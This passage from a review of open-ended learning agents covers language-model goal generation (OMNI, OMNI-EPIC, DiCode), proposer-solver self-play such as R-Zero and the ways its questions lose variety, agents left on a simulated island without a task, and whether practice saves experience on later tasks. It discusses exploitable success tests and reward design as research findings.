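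In 10,000 episodes, the agent collected about 9,000 differently worded goals. Some were abstract, such as wasting food or using all three types of potato in a dish. The total overstates their variety because it counts synonyms such as "grab" and "pick up" separately. To check usefulness, Colas and colleagues wrote 69 goals, such as slicing a yellow potato, and did not show them to the agent. Its stored action sequences achieved 98% of these goals, compared with 100% for an agent trained on that list. However, the researchers had to search the agent's memory with an exact test for each goal to find the right sequences, because the relabeller had often described something else.

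The goal generator added surprisingly little variety. Changing the relabeller's prompt had a larger and more lasting effect. Colas and colleagues replaced the prompt's 11 simple examples with more abstract ones, such as finding out whether a key holder has something on it, and the agent then collected more varied and complex goals. Nearly all the generator's complex goals were recipes, which the researchers attribute to the kitchen environment's limited scope. The experiments also took 550,000 calls to ChatGPT and cost about $4,400 at 2023 prices, even though the agent used about the cheapest learning method possible.

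### Which learnable tasks are interesting?

An agent guided by learning progress could spend forever arranging cutlery in slightly new patterns and improve each time. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, argue that no simple formula can rule this out. If an agent earns rewards for novelty, for instance, it may produce endless trivial differences. They propose asking a language model instead, since people often write about what they find interesting or boring. They call a language model used for this purpose a model of interestingness. OMNI works as follows:

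1. It regularly tests the agent and calculates its learning progress on every task.
2. It tells the language model which tasks the agent does well, and asks which others a person would find interesting to learn next.
3. It multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.
4. It rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them as probabilities for choosing what to practise.

Suppose an agent that chose tasks by learning progress alone would spend 40% of its practice collecting seven pieces of wood, 40% collecting eight, and 20% making a stone pickaxe. If the language model labels both wood tasks boring, the pickaxe's share rises to 99.6%.

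Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in a version of Crafter with 15 tasks that they considered interesting, 90 numerical repeats such as the wood tasks, and 1,023 tasks on which they assumed the agent would always fail. The table shows median results from ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| Choice of tasks | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned | Success on interesting tasks |
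|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% |

OMNI's agents also learned more of the repetitive tasks, although they rarely practised them. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks of up to five instructions, OMNI's agents learned eight tasks, while agents that chose tasks by learning progress learned four and agents that chose at random learned one.

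An ideal judge designed by the researchers produced almost the same results as the language model. This shows only that the model agreed with the researchers about which tasks were boring, and numerical repeats are an easy case. Such repeats can also be useful. In the Craftax experiments by Pappalardo and colleagues, collecting small amounts of wood helped agents learn to collect 64 pieces.

Zhang and colleagues also tried OMNI without a fixed list of tasks, in a simulated 3D kitchen. GPT-4 receives lists of what the agent can and can't do, proposes new tasks, and writes each one as a series of conditions for the simulator to check. Using a series allows a task to describe events over time. To pick up an apple and put it down, for example, the agent must reach a state in which it holds the apple and then one in which it doesn't.

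In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, but couldn't yet pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. Its code for the first suggestion requires the potato to be visible, then the knife, and then the potato to be sliced, but doesn't check that the agent is holding the knife.

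OMNI's agents learned 13 tasks in this kitchen, while agents that chose tasks by learning progress learned two and those that chose at random learned none. However, the other agents practised randomly generated tasks, which could require up to ten states in a row and were mostly too hard. GPT-4's tasks were clearly easier to learn, but the experiment doesn't show how much it helped that they were interesting.

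### Writing the task and the world together

In the kitchen, GPT-4 could propose only tasks that the simulated objects allowed. OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, introduced, removes part of this limit by having a language model write each task's environment as a program. It repeats the following cycle:

1. It picks a random task from an archive, which starts with three descriptions written by the researchers, and retrieves the most similar tasks, including ones that the robot failed to learn.
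2. A language model reads these tasks and describes a new one that should be both learnable and interesting.
3. The model writes Python code that builds the world in a physics simulator, calculates the reward, ends the attempt and tests for success. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error messages and has up to five tries to correct it.
4. A second check compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.
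5. A robot trains on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task it has already learned.
6. If the robot passes the success test, the task enters the archive as learned. If not, the model changes the reward or simplifies the world and the robot tries again. After a set number of attempts, the task enters the archive as failed.

One sequence of tasks began with a bridge with gaps, one of the three starting descriptions. The model then proposed a bridge with moving segments. The code for such a task has to place the robot at one end, keep the segments moving, reward progress across the bridge and end the attempt if the robot falls. After the robot learned to cross both bridges, the model combined them into a bridge with gaps and moving segments. The robot continued training from its policy for the moving-segment bridge and learned to cross the new one too.

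Failures also influenced later proposals. The robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later tasks with platforms did not require it to push anything across them. When the robot failed to cross an obstacle course, the model proposed one with fewer obstacles. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the second check discarded one as uninteresting.

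OMNI-EPIC reports two main comparisons. The first measured variety by generating tasks without training a robot, assuming that it would have learned every task, and counting how many regions of a map of task descriptions and code the tasks covered. The full system covered significantly more regions than versions without the archive or without the interestingness checks, although each version had only three runs. The benefit of the archive supports the earlier point that feeding a model its own history is different from sampling it repeatedly. However, a task can increase this measure of variety even if no robot could learn it.

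The other comparison did involve training and had five runs per version. It counted tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually learned, and that a language model judged interesting given the tasks already solved. OMNI-EPIC again did significantly better, and its count was still rising when the runs ended. This measure is partly circular, because OMNI-EPIC selects its tasks using much the same test. The runs were also short, with only a couple of dozen tasks. AdA took about a month to level off, so a rising curve over a short run is weak evidence that a system can continue indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues expect a model of interestingness to become unreliable if researchers train a task generator to satisfy it, and they suggest regularly updating the model with human judgments.

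OMNI-EPIC trains a separate policy for each task, so it has no single agent that can be given different goals. In *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL*, Pourcel, Carta and colleagues (2024) instead train one agent on all its goals. A language model writes each goal as code for a reward function, taking into account how learnable and difficult the goal seems. The agent then uses learning progress to choose among these goals. In preliminary experiments, this method produced a higher proportion of learnable goals than a version of OMNI-EPIC adapted to a single agent.

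### Generated worlds since 2025

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026), a more recent paper that shares two authors with OMNI-EPIC, describes DiCode, a system that trains an agent to play the difficult game Craftax. A language model writes practice levels as code, and can change the landscape, the agent's starting equipment and the rules of combat. Each level has a goal built from the game's existing achievements.

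DiCode builds new levels from old ones that the agent completes at least half the time, provided that the agent rarely completes any level already derived from them. The new levels are therefore meant to fall between what the agent can do and what it can't. Among the old levels that qualify, DiCode favours those with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This value is highest when p is 50%. The agent spends 20% of its training in the real game, so the language model also receives up-to-date information about how well the agent plays it.

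Craftax gives frequent rewards for simple things such as eating, and agents collected these instead of attempting the goal generated for the level. The language model then couldn't distinguish levels that were too hard from levels whose goal the agent was ignoring. Mitsides and colleagues solved this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average score in the real game.

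DiCode's agents scored 17% higher on average than agents trained with the best alternative method, and sometimes succeeded at late-game combat tasks that agents trained with earlier methods never completed. Better language models produced better sequences of levels. These results are firmer evidence of usefulness than OMNI-EPIC's growing archive, because the final test is a game that the language model didn't write. But DiCode also uses goal generation more narrowly, since people chose the game and its list of achievements, and the model only generates practice levels for it.

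Other recent systems divide the work differently. In *HERAKLES* (2025), a language model reaches new goals by choosing among goals that a lower-level policy has already mastered. *PlayTrain* (2026) trains agents in JavaScript games written by language models. MAGELLAN, Gaven and colleagues' predictor of learning progress, could help such systems choose what to practise. People still supply many goals directly. *SIMA 2* (2025), an agent built on Google's Gemini model to play 3D games, got most of the tasks for its main reinforcement-learning stage from paid participants who explored the games and suggested things to do.

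### When the judge of success is wrong

A goal the agent can't score correctly may do more harm than good. The early systems judged success in different ways, with different kinds of error:

| System | How it judges success | Reported reliability |
|---|---|---|
| ELLM | Compares the goal with a caption | Many false successes with a learned captioner, few missed ones |
| Voyager | GPT-4 reads a description of the game state | Occasionally misses successes |
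| LMA3 | ChatGPT reads a transcript | Accepts 9% of failures and misses 9% of successes |
| OMNI-EPIC | Runs code written by a language model | Agrees with human judges 72.7% of the time |

Voyager found 73% fewer items without its judge, so an imperfect judge can be much better than none. ELLM's agents still did fairly well with a learned captioner, which made more mistakes than the exact one it replaced.

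LMA3's seemingly low error rates matter more for harder goals. Suppose the agent achieves a new goal in five of 100 attempts. ChatGPT would recognise four or five of these successes, but would also accept about nine of the 95 failures, so roughly two-thirds of the recorded successes would be false. Since the agent keeps only the shortest sequence of actions for each goal, a short sequence that doesn't work could also replace a longer one that does. The 9% rate at which ChatGPT accepts failures comes from only 44 failed attempts, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

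OMNI-EPIC keeps its success test separate from the reward that trains the robot. Faldor and colleagues argue that this makes the test harder to exploit, because the robot isn't learning to pass it. However, the same language model writes both, so a misunderstanding can affect both. The published code for one generated task, cleaning up a construction site, has this problem. According to the task description, the robot must pick up 15 pieces of debris, carry them one at a time and put each in the correct bin. But the simulated robot can only drive, turn and jump, and the bins are solid blocks. The code counts a piece as picked up once the robot touches it and as placed once it touches the right block. A robot could therefore pass by pushing each piece against the right block and driving back to its starting point, without carrying anything. No robot was trained on this task, because it came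 from the run in which the researchers assumed every task would succeed.

A person watching the robot would notice the mismatch immediately. In 2024, Faldor and colleagues tried a model that could process images of the robot's behaviour, but found such models too inaccurate.

### Human culture or borrowed goals?

Colas and colleagues defend borrowing goals from language models on the grounds that people borrow goals from each other. Examples include clapping to encourage someone, finishing college and learning the piano, which an agent that learned alone would have no reason to discover. They see a language model as a crude substitute for the culture in which a child grows up. Du and colleagues add that people rely on prior knowledge even in unfamiliar video games, where they expect keys to open doors and ladders to be climbable. They cite an experiment in which people explored a game much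 less effectively when researchers removed these cues.

One objection is that the agent invents nothing, because the goals come from people's writing. Whether this is fair depends partly on what counts as the agent. In Voyager, GPT-4 proposes the goals, writes the skills and judges the results, so it would be odd to treat it as an outside teacher. In OMNI-EPIC, the robot only learns the tasks it is given, so the language model is much more like a teacher. The comparison with culture is also limited, because a child can eventually change the culture it learned from, while the language models in these systems keep the same weights whatever the agent discovers. OMNI-EPIC's archive partly makes up for this, since it records what the robot has learned and affects later proposals.

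The other objection is that the goals may be new only to the agent. Faldor and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that OMNI-EPIC reproduces environments from the model's training data. They reply that copies would still be useful, that they searched online and found no matches, and that longer runs might produce more original environments. Their search is reasonable evidence against exact copying. But a bridge with both gaps and moving segments is a new combination of familiar parts, which Boden calls combinational creativity. It meets her standard better than IMAGINE's sentences do, because the model selected parts that make sense together. OMNI-EPIC also went well beyond its three starting tasks, which had no moving objects, by adding levers, lifts and moving obstacles, though all of these are common in video games.

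For a household robot, goals borrowed from human writing may be exactly what people want. They are a problem if the agent is meant to discover things people haven't thought of, or if its world differs from the one people write about. The copper sword was a sensible guess given the game's wood, stone and iron swords, but it was wrong for the version Voyager played. In Crafter, the model overlooked the wood pickaxe. Du and colleagues suggest adding a novelty reward, which could lead an agent to useful actions the model never mentions. The main experiments used kitchens, untidy rooms, Minecraft-like games and obstacle courses, where ordinary human knowledge is a good guide. A world with unfamiliar rules would be a harder test, because the agent would have to find out which of the model's suggestions made sense there.

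## Do language-model agents keep inventing new tasks when nobody supplies them?

OMNI-EPIC's runs were too short to show whether a language model eventually runs out of new tasks to propose. Two other kinds of experiment test this more directly. Some are training loops in which one copy of a model invents problems and another learns to solve them. Others leave an agent alone with a computer or a simulated body and no task. The models in both kinds always produce another task, but they often settle into variations on a few types, especially when nothing records their earlier proposals.

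### How a proposer earns its reward

The training loops divide the work between a proposer, which writes tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. In Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, one model plays both roles. It invents puzzles about short programs, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. If the solver's average success rate on a puzzle is p, the proposer receives

r = 1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and 0 if p is 0 or 1.

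The most rewarding puzzles are therefore those that the solver only occasionally solves. R-Zero, from the same year, applies a similar idea to mathematics without any outside check. Its proposer and solver start as copies of the same model and train in turns. The solver answers each new question several times, and s is the share of its answers that match the most common one. The proposer's reward is

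r = min(s, 1 − s).

If five of ten answers agree, the reward is at its maximum of 0.5. If nine agree, it is at most 0.1, because the question is probably too easy. The solver then trains on questions with moderate agreement, treating its most common answer to each as correct.

Both rewards depend on how the solver's answers turn out, not on the question's topic. If the solver correctly answers about half of the questions about when one polynomial is divisible by another, the proposer can change a coefficient and earn the full reward again. Once practice makes the solver reliable, the proposer can restore the difficulty and the reward by making the polynomials slightly longer. The robot arm that placed a puck ever more precisely could improve forever in the same way. R-Zero also has a weakness similar to the problem of the lamp that switches on and off at random, because an ambiguous question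 that always splits the solver's answers evenly earns the maximum reward however long the solver trains.

R-Zero subtracts a penalty for repetition from the proposer's reward. It groups the questions in each batch by overlapping wording, and the penalty for a question is its group's share of the batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies two gaps in this rule. The penalty doesn't cover questions repeated from earlier batches, and the proposer can avoid it within a batch by changing the wording. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits may share few words with one about cars and wheels but need the same calculation.

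### How quickly the questions narrow

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, measured the loss of variety by sorting about 12,500 existing mathematics problems into 128 groups by meaning, then assigning each new question to the nearest group. Questions from an untrained model with 4 billion parameters fell into 89 of the groups. After R-Zero's training, they fell into 65, and the ten largest groups held 80% of the questions, up from 61%. One group held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average.

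Almost all the questions in that group were about polynomial divisibility. In one, the solver must find the smallest n that makes xⁿ + xⁿ⁻¹ + … + 1 divisible by x³ + x² + x + 1. Two others change only the divisor, to x⁴ + 1 and x² + x + 1. In a fourth, the solver must find the smallest positive n that makes xⁿ + 1 divisible by x² + x + 1. No such n exists, because the roots of the divisor are cube roots of 1 and no power of them equals −1. R-Zero cannot reject such a question if the solver's wrong answers happen to disagree.

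Li and colleagues found that repetition increased while R-Zero's penalty for it was falling. They used GPT-4o to compare new questions with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds of training, and it classified 71% as repeats at first and 84% by the end. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds but fell back to 42.9 after five.

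The collapse can happen in a single round. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, trained R-Zero for five rounds and found that most of the change came between the first and second. The questions became much easier for the solver, whose average success rate rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with 4 billion parameters and from 0.71 to 0.92 with 8 billion. Only questions with success rates between 0.3 and 0.7 were eligible for training the solver. The effective number of question types also stopped changing at about this time. Two other measures, the overlap in wording and the share of questions unlike any from earlier rounds, stayed flat throughout and so did not reveal the collapse. A remedy might come too late to help if it is applied only after an experimenter notices that the questions are repetitive.

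The proposer's answers also became less reliable. In the experiments by Dineen and colleagues, the proposer supplied an answer with each question, and the solver learned from it. Between 56% and 81% of these answers were correct in the first round, depending on the version, but only 32–39% were correct in the last. Accuracy fell in every version, including those with more varied questions.

### Three ways to keep the questions varied

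Mishra's remedy, called Prism, gives larger rewards for questions from neglected parts of the map:

r = z × (1 + 5e^(−n/m)).

Here z measures whether the difficulty is suitable, n is how often the proposer has recently used the question's group, and m is the average of n over all groups. A question from an unused group earns six times as much as an equally suitable one from a heavily overused group. An unsuitable question earns nothing, however unusual it is.

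With this reward, the questions covered 107 groups instead of 65, and the solver beat R-Zero's on all seven benchmarks by one to four percentage points. When Mishra changed the 5 in the formula, which sets the strength of the bonus, to 1 or 8, the solver scored slightly below R-Zero's on the one benchmark used for this test. Prism measures variety on the same map that it rewards the proposer for covering, so the rise to 107 groups is partly to be expected. The map consists of existing problems, so Prism can encourage neglected types of mathematics but cannot detect a type that the map doesn't contain.

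R-Diverse compares each question with a memory of those from earlier rounds. Another model translates each question into a short program that would solve it, and the proposer loses reward if the program resembles those for past questions. With this penalty, the 4-billion-parameter solver kept improving for all five rounds, reaching a score of 52.6. Removing both the memory-based penalty and the replay of old questions lowered its score by 3.0 points, while comparing wording instead of programs lowered it by 2.1. However, the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged to be repeats fell only from 59% to 53% during training.

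Vocabulary dropout is a much cruder method that bans a random 15% or 25% of the tokens, or pieces of words, that the proposer can write. The proposer can work around any one ban, but it can't rely on a fixed phrasing because the banned tokens change with each batch. Dineen and colleagues compare this with the rules of a game such as Go, which limit a player's moves and so help to keep self-play productive.

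A 25% ban raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's average score from 39.4 to 43.8. The untrained model had scored 38.9, so five rounds of ordinary R-Zero had added only 0.5 points. The smaller model's score rose from 38.3 to 39.3 with a 15% ban but fell to 36.5 with a 25% ban. To test whether better questions explained the larger model's gain, the researchers kept only questions whose answers another model confirmed and used them to train a fresh 4-billion-parameter solver. It averaged 41.3 with questions written under the ban and 38.2 with ordinary R-Zero questions. Restricting the words a model can use therefore changed the substance of its questions too, although the method gives the proposer no information about which topics it has neglected.

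### Do larger models take longer to stall?

In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a similar loop to teach language models to call software tools. The proposer writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct call. Its difficulty reward is 1 if the solver succeeds in between 25% and 75% of eight attempts, falls smoothly outside that range, and is 0 if the solver never succeeds. To prevent repetition, the researchers' program randomly chooses a subject area, the number of tools and the number of calls and puts them in the proposer's prompt, so some of the variety comes from settings that people chose.

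With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 25% to 48%, slightly more than when the researchers trained the same model on any of four existing datasets. The tasks also became more complex, although every one was still a request that tool calls could fulfil. An early task offered a single tool with two parameters, but by the third round, a request for a flight and a hotel needed two coordinated calls to tools with 11 parameters between them.

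The researchers also tried a proposer that didn't learn, and the solver reached 42% with it. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement therefore did not depend on the proposer adapting to the solver.

When the researchers extended training to five rounds, the smaller models usually peaked around the third and then levelled off or got slightly worse. A 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the end, though it had gained much less than the smaller models in the first three rounds, rising from 44% to 48.5%. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that greater capacity delays the point at which proposer and solver stop challenging each other. Five rounds are too few to tell whether a large enough model would ever reach that point. These results measure the solver's accuracy, not the range of tasks.

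Scale alone does not guarantee varied queries. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several much more capable models to write 1,000 queries each without any examples. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set effectively contains. DeepSeek-V4's queries scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5's scored 11.1, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. A reference set of only 175 instructions scored 20.0, and prompting the proposer with that whole set raised the score to 29.1. No proposer was trained in these tests, so a narrow range of queries can come from the model's existing tendencies as well as from a reward.

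### Agents with no assigned task

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let an agent based on a 4-billion-parameter model read and write files, run code and keep notes between runs. They prompted it to be curious and to propose a task whenever a user had not supplied one. On its own, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs to identify perfect and square numbers. The researchers point out that such exercises are common in the text used to train language models.

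Some of the repetition came from poor notes. If the agent didn't record a task, it often proposed the same one in the next run, even if it had recorded the result. It proposed the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, action and outcome together. People could also steer it towards something newer, but only for one run, because it did not save their advice. When the prompt encouraged it to explore its files, it often kept rereading the same ones. These are qualitative observations of a small model, so they show some ways an agent can get stuck but not how often it does.

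More capable models behave differently when they have no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Stefan Szeider (2025) ran six leading models 18 times in total with a persistent memory and no task. Their behaviour fell into three patterns: carrying out projects over many cycles, investigating their own thought processes, and theorising about their own nature. Some models followed the same pattern in every run, so an agent's behaviour may be quite predictable from the model it uses, even without an assigned task.

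### Thirty hours on an island

The most detailed study of this kind, *Is this machine playing?*, appeared in 2026. The researchers placed 13 agents on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, a coding assistant. The island had raised platforms, a tall peak called the Spire, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. Agents received the positions of these objects as text and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. The instructions did not mention that the rock produced extra cubes after a hard enough impact.

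Each session opened with the word "Begin". Whenever the model stopped, a program sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." One file described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring and learning. Every hour the program restarted the conversation and reset the island, but the agent kept its notes and any programs it had written.

The agents stacked towers, climbed platforms, drew shapes with the cubes and tested how objects behaved. Eight of them reached the top of the Spire. One used the ring as a basketball hoop, then set up ten cubes as bowling pins and rolled the rock at them. Another surrounded a structure with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way around without touching the ground. An agent that can only represent goals as target states could not represent this goal, because it concerns a whole sequence of movements.

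The agents could also set themselves goals with faulty tests of success. One wrote a program to juggle two blocks, recorded a success after ten cycles and built a monument to celebrate. It later ran the program for 50 cycles, which took only 2.4 seconds, less than the roughly 2.6 seconds a single throw needed to go up and come down. The agent worked out that its program had been grabbing each block again almost immediately after releasing it. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules, so it corrected its own goal-achievement function, which IMAGINE could not do.

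Some agents chose less varied tasks later. The one that had played basketball and bowling spent most of hours 15 to 30 laying out a different pattern every hour, including a sundial, several geometric shapes and then a series of constellations. Another drew a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of a session, it checked its list of earlier figures and chose one that wasn't there, such as a butterfly, an hourglass or a sailboat to go with an earlier anchor.

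This procedure guarantees a new figure every time, but an observer can soon learn the rule behind it. In Sigaud and colleagues' terms, the agent keeps producing goals within one goal space instead of creating new spaces. Other agents developed an activity further. One kept returning to a simple game of throwing and catching over more than 20 hours, adding new heights, timing rules and extra objects, so that its goals built on one another, unlike the drawings.

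### Useful techniques and false beliefs

The researchers then gave each agent four one-hour tasks on a fresh copy of the island, and compared it with 13 agents that had the same model and instructions but no experience there:

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Build five-block towers | 8 of 13 agents built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
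| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest possible tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

The model's weights were identical in both groups, so the advantage had to come from the agents' files. To find out which parts mattered, the researchers deleted every mention of one technique from an agent's memory and ran each task five more times. One agent had learned to make extra cubes by throwing the rock. Without its notes on this technique, it built an average of two towers instead of six. Two is the most that the original 12 cubes allow. Its results on the other three tasks did not change.

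A second agent knew that a block flies higher if thrown mid-jump. After the researchers deleted this knowledge, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds. However, it put more objects on the Spire in the separate task, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable.

Six agents discovered the jumping throw during their 30 hours. The designers had not known it was possible. GPT-5.5 had added the rule without being asked when it wrote the code for the island.

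Notes could also make an agent perform worse. One agent had recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Deleting this false belief made its tallest tower significantly taller. Another agent, the one that drew a figure in 25 consecutive sessions, concluded that jumping was useless for climbing, marked this as "verified", and advised itself not to waste time on it. It never got onto a platform. A mistaken note can narrow the goals an agent tries, because the agent has no reason to test something it has recorded as impossible.

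The deletions are good evidence that particular notes caused particular abilities, since they changed little else about the agent. But the researchers chose three agents for these tests, so the results don't show how common useful or harmful notes are.

### How much did the researchers' choices shape the results?

The description of a curious, easily bored character hints that agents should try new things, so the researchers ran five more agents without it and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the agents' range of activities. This suggests that the variety didn't depend on the description, although a test of five agents could easily miss a moderate effect. The agents also kept their memory templates, which asked them to record techniques and note what would confirm or refute a hypothesis. Those instructions could encourage experiments even without the word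 "curious".

The continual messages and hourly restarts may matter more. In earlier trials, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, and restarting them every hour helped. The 30-hour runs therefore show that an agent can keep finding things to do if a program regularly restarts it and tells it to continue, but not that it would do so unaided.

The prompt alone did not produce the same behaviour in other models. Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 received the same description of a curious character but took up far fewer activities. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded laying out a pattern. The agents also ran in different coding assistants, so the model may not be the only cause of the difference.

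The way the researchers counted activities limits what one can conclude about novelty. They watched some recordings of the agents, drew up a fixed list of activities, and used it to label the rest. The list for the hour-by-hour record had 25 labels, including five catch-all categories such as "other sport". The number of distinct labels therefore has to level off eventually, even if an agent keeps inventing activities. A butterfly and a sailboat both count as drawings, and two different new sports would both count as "other sport". The labels can show that an agent switched from climbing to drawing, but not whether its later drawings or games were more original.

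Claude Opus 4.7 classified the behaviour of agents that used the same model, so it might interpret that behaviour the same way they did. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, rated how playful the agents were and gave those using Opus 4.7 about five times the total score of those using the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its instructions required visible action in the simulated world, so an agent could not score just by describing a game. But the total adds up ratings for separate episodes, so an agent can score highly either by doing many things or by doing unusually playful ones. The comparison on the four tasks avoids these problems because it counts objects, towers and throws.

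### How far do the two kinds of evidence agree?

Keeping a record of past tasks seems to help. R-Diverse did worse without its memory of earlier questions, the agent that wrote calculators repeated itself less when it kept better notes, and the agent that consulted its list of drawings never ran out of subjects. But a record only helps an agent avoid what is on it. R-Diverse penalises similar solutions, which pushes the proposer further than avoiding exact repeats would. The island agent could satisfy its rule by changing the picture.

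R-Zero and the island agents became repetitive for different reasons. R-Zero's reward changed the proposer's weights, and after training its questions covered fewer groups. The island agents' weights stayed the same, so their late preference for patterns must have come from the model's existing tendencies, their notes and the world around them. Their 30 hours don't show what would happen if researchers trained a model on the goals it set itself. The collapse of small models trained on mathematics also doesn't mean a more capable agent will collapse in the same way.

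The settings also restricted what both groups could invent. The proposers were told to write mathematics problems or tool calls, and the island was reset to the same 12 cubes every hour, so an agent could not continue earlier building. Some of the levelling off may therefore reflect the task format or the world rather than the agents' own limits. A longer run on an island that kept its buildings could help distinguish these causes.

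Even the ranking of models changes with the setting. When Yu and colleagues asked for 1,000 queries, GPT-5.5 wrote more varied ones than Claude Opus 4.7, but the agents using Opus had a much wider range of activities on the island. Listing many different tasks and finding different things to do over 30 hours seem to be separate abilities, so a test of one may predict the other poorly.

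## Does practising self-set goals save experience on later tasks?

After 30 hours of practice on a simulated island, agents did better than unpractised ones on three of four one-hour tasks. Thirty hours is a lot of practice for four hours of tasks, unless many more tasks follow. An agent is sample-efficient if it needs little experience to reach a given level of performance. Counting only the experience on the later task can make an agent look sample-efficient even if practising took far more steps than it saved.

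### When practice pays for itself

Suppose a robot arm practises its own goals for 1,000,000 steps and can then learn each new task in 50,000 steps instead of 250,000. The practice saves 200,000 steps per task.

| Later tasks | Total steps without practice | Total steps with practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | 1,050,000 |
| 5 | 1,250,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 6 | 1,500,000 | 1,300,000 |
| 20 | 5,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

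By the end of the fifth task, the arm has saved as many steps as practice took, so practice gives a net saving from the sixth task on. In general, if practice takes P steps and reduces the steps needed for each task from S to A, it gives a net saving once the number of tasks exceeds P / (S − A).

The formula counts all steps equally, though some often take more time and resources than others. Practice needs no outside reward and takes few resources in a fast simulator, but on a physical robot it takes time and wears out parts. The formula also can't be used when an agent without practice never learns the task, because S is then unknown. In Forestier and colleagues' Minecraft experiment, agents that didn't practise other goals never learned to move the cart, so if moving it was the aim, that practice was worth almost any number of steps.

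### Relabelling old experience

Hindsight relabelling needs no extra steps in the environment because it reuses steps the agent has already taken. The original 2017 experiments can't show how many steps it saves, because without it the simulated arm never learned its three tasks and the bit-flipping agent never matched the longest rows of bits. A row of 50 bits has about 10¹⁵ possible arrangements, so an agent can't rely on finding the right one by chance.

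When Andrychowicz and colleagues rewarded the arm for bringing the object closer to the target, it failed all three tasks, with or without relabelling. One likely reason is that such a reward penalises clumsy pushes in the wrong direction, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box. When they used the same target in every episode, relabelling still helped a great deal, but the arm learned faster when the targets varied. They therefore recommended training on many goals even if only one matters.

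Methods that aim to save experience, such as *GCHR* (2025), still commonly start from relabelling. But relabelling depends on the agent getting near the goals that matter. According to *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024), the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with distance, so an agent with a distant goal may have only failures to relabel.

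### Curiosity before a task

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) introduced *URLB*, a benchmark for practice without external rewards. An agent first controls a simulated two-legged walker, four-legged robot or arm for up to two million steps with only an intrinsic reward. It then has 100,000 steps to learn one of four tasks for that body, such as walking or jumping, from an ordinary reward. The benchmark counts as solved if agents match the performance of an agent that trained on each task's reward for two million steps. An agent that reached this level on all four tasks after practising once would use 2.4 million steps instead of 8 million, and it would already save steps by the second task.

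None of the eight methods they tested came close to this on most tasks. The best reached 40–70% of the target performance. Three of the methods were forms of curiosity. ICM rewards errors in predicting the next state, Disagreement rewards differences between the predictions of several models, and RND rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. These are some of their average scores when agents received exact positions and velocities instead of images:

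| Task | No practice | ICM | Disagreement | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 748 | 713 | 782 | 828 |
| Four-legged walking | 229 | 143 | 721 | 826 |
| Four-legged jumping | 236 | 205 | 668 | 590 |
| Arm reaching to the bottom right | 117 | 119 | 122 | 100 |

Two million steps of practice more than tripled the four-legged robot's walking score with two of the methods and gave no benefit with the third, and made almost no difference to the reaching task. Longer practice didn't reliably help. In nine of 18 comparisons that Laskin and colleagues made between groups of methods, performance stayed level or fell as practice continued. With ICM, the four-legged robot scored lower on all four of its tasks after two million steps of practice than after 100,000.

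Methods that practise a set of labelled skills, such as DIAYN, did worse overall than curiosity. Laskin and colleagues suspect these methods had too few skills. DIAYN had 16 labels, and a robot can earn its reward by lying on the ground in 16 distinguishable ways. Earlier test environments hid this problem by ending the episode whenever the robot fell, which in effect trained the agent to stay upright. The benchmark left out agents that pursue target states, so it is only weak evidence about most goal-setting agents in this field.

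A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal scores on the image version with an agent that also learned a model of its environment. However, such a model is unusually useful here because the environment is almost identical during practice and testing.

### Practice on self-imposed goals

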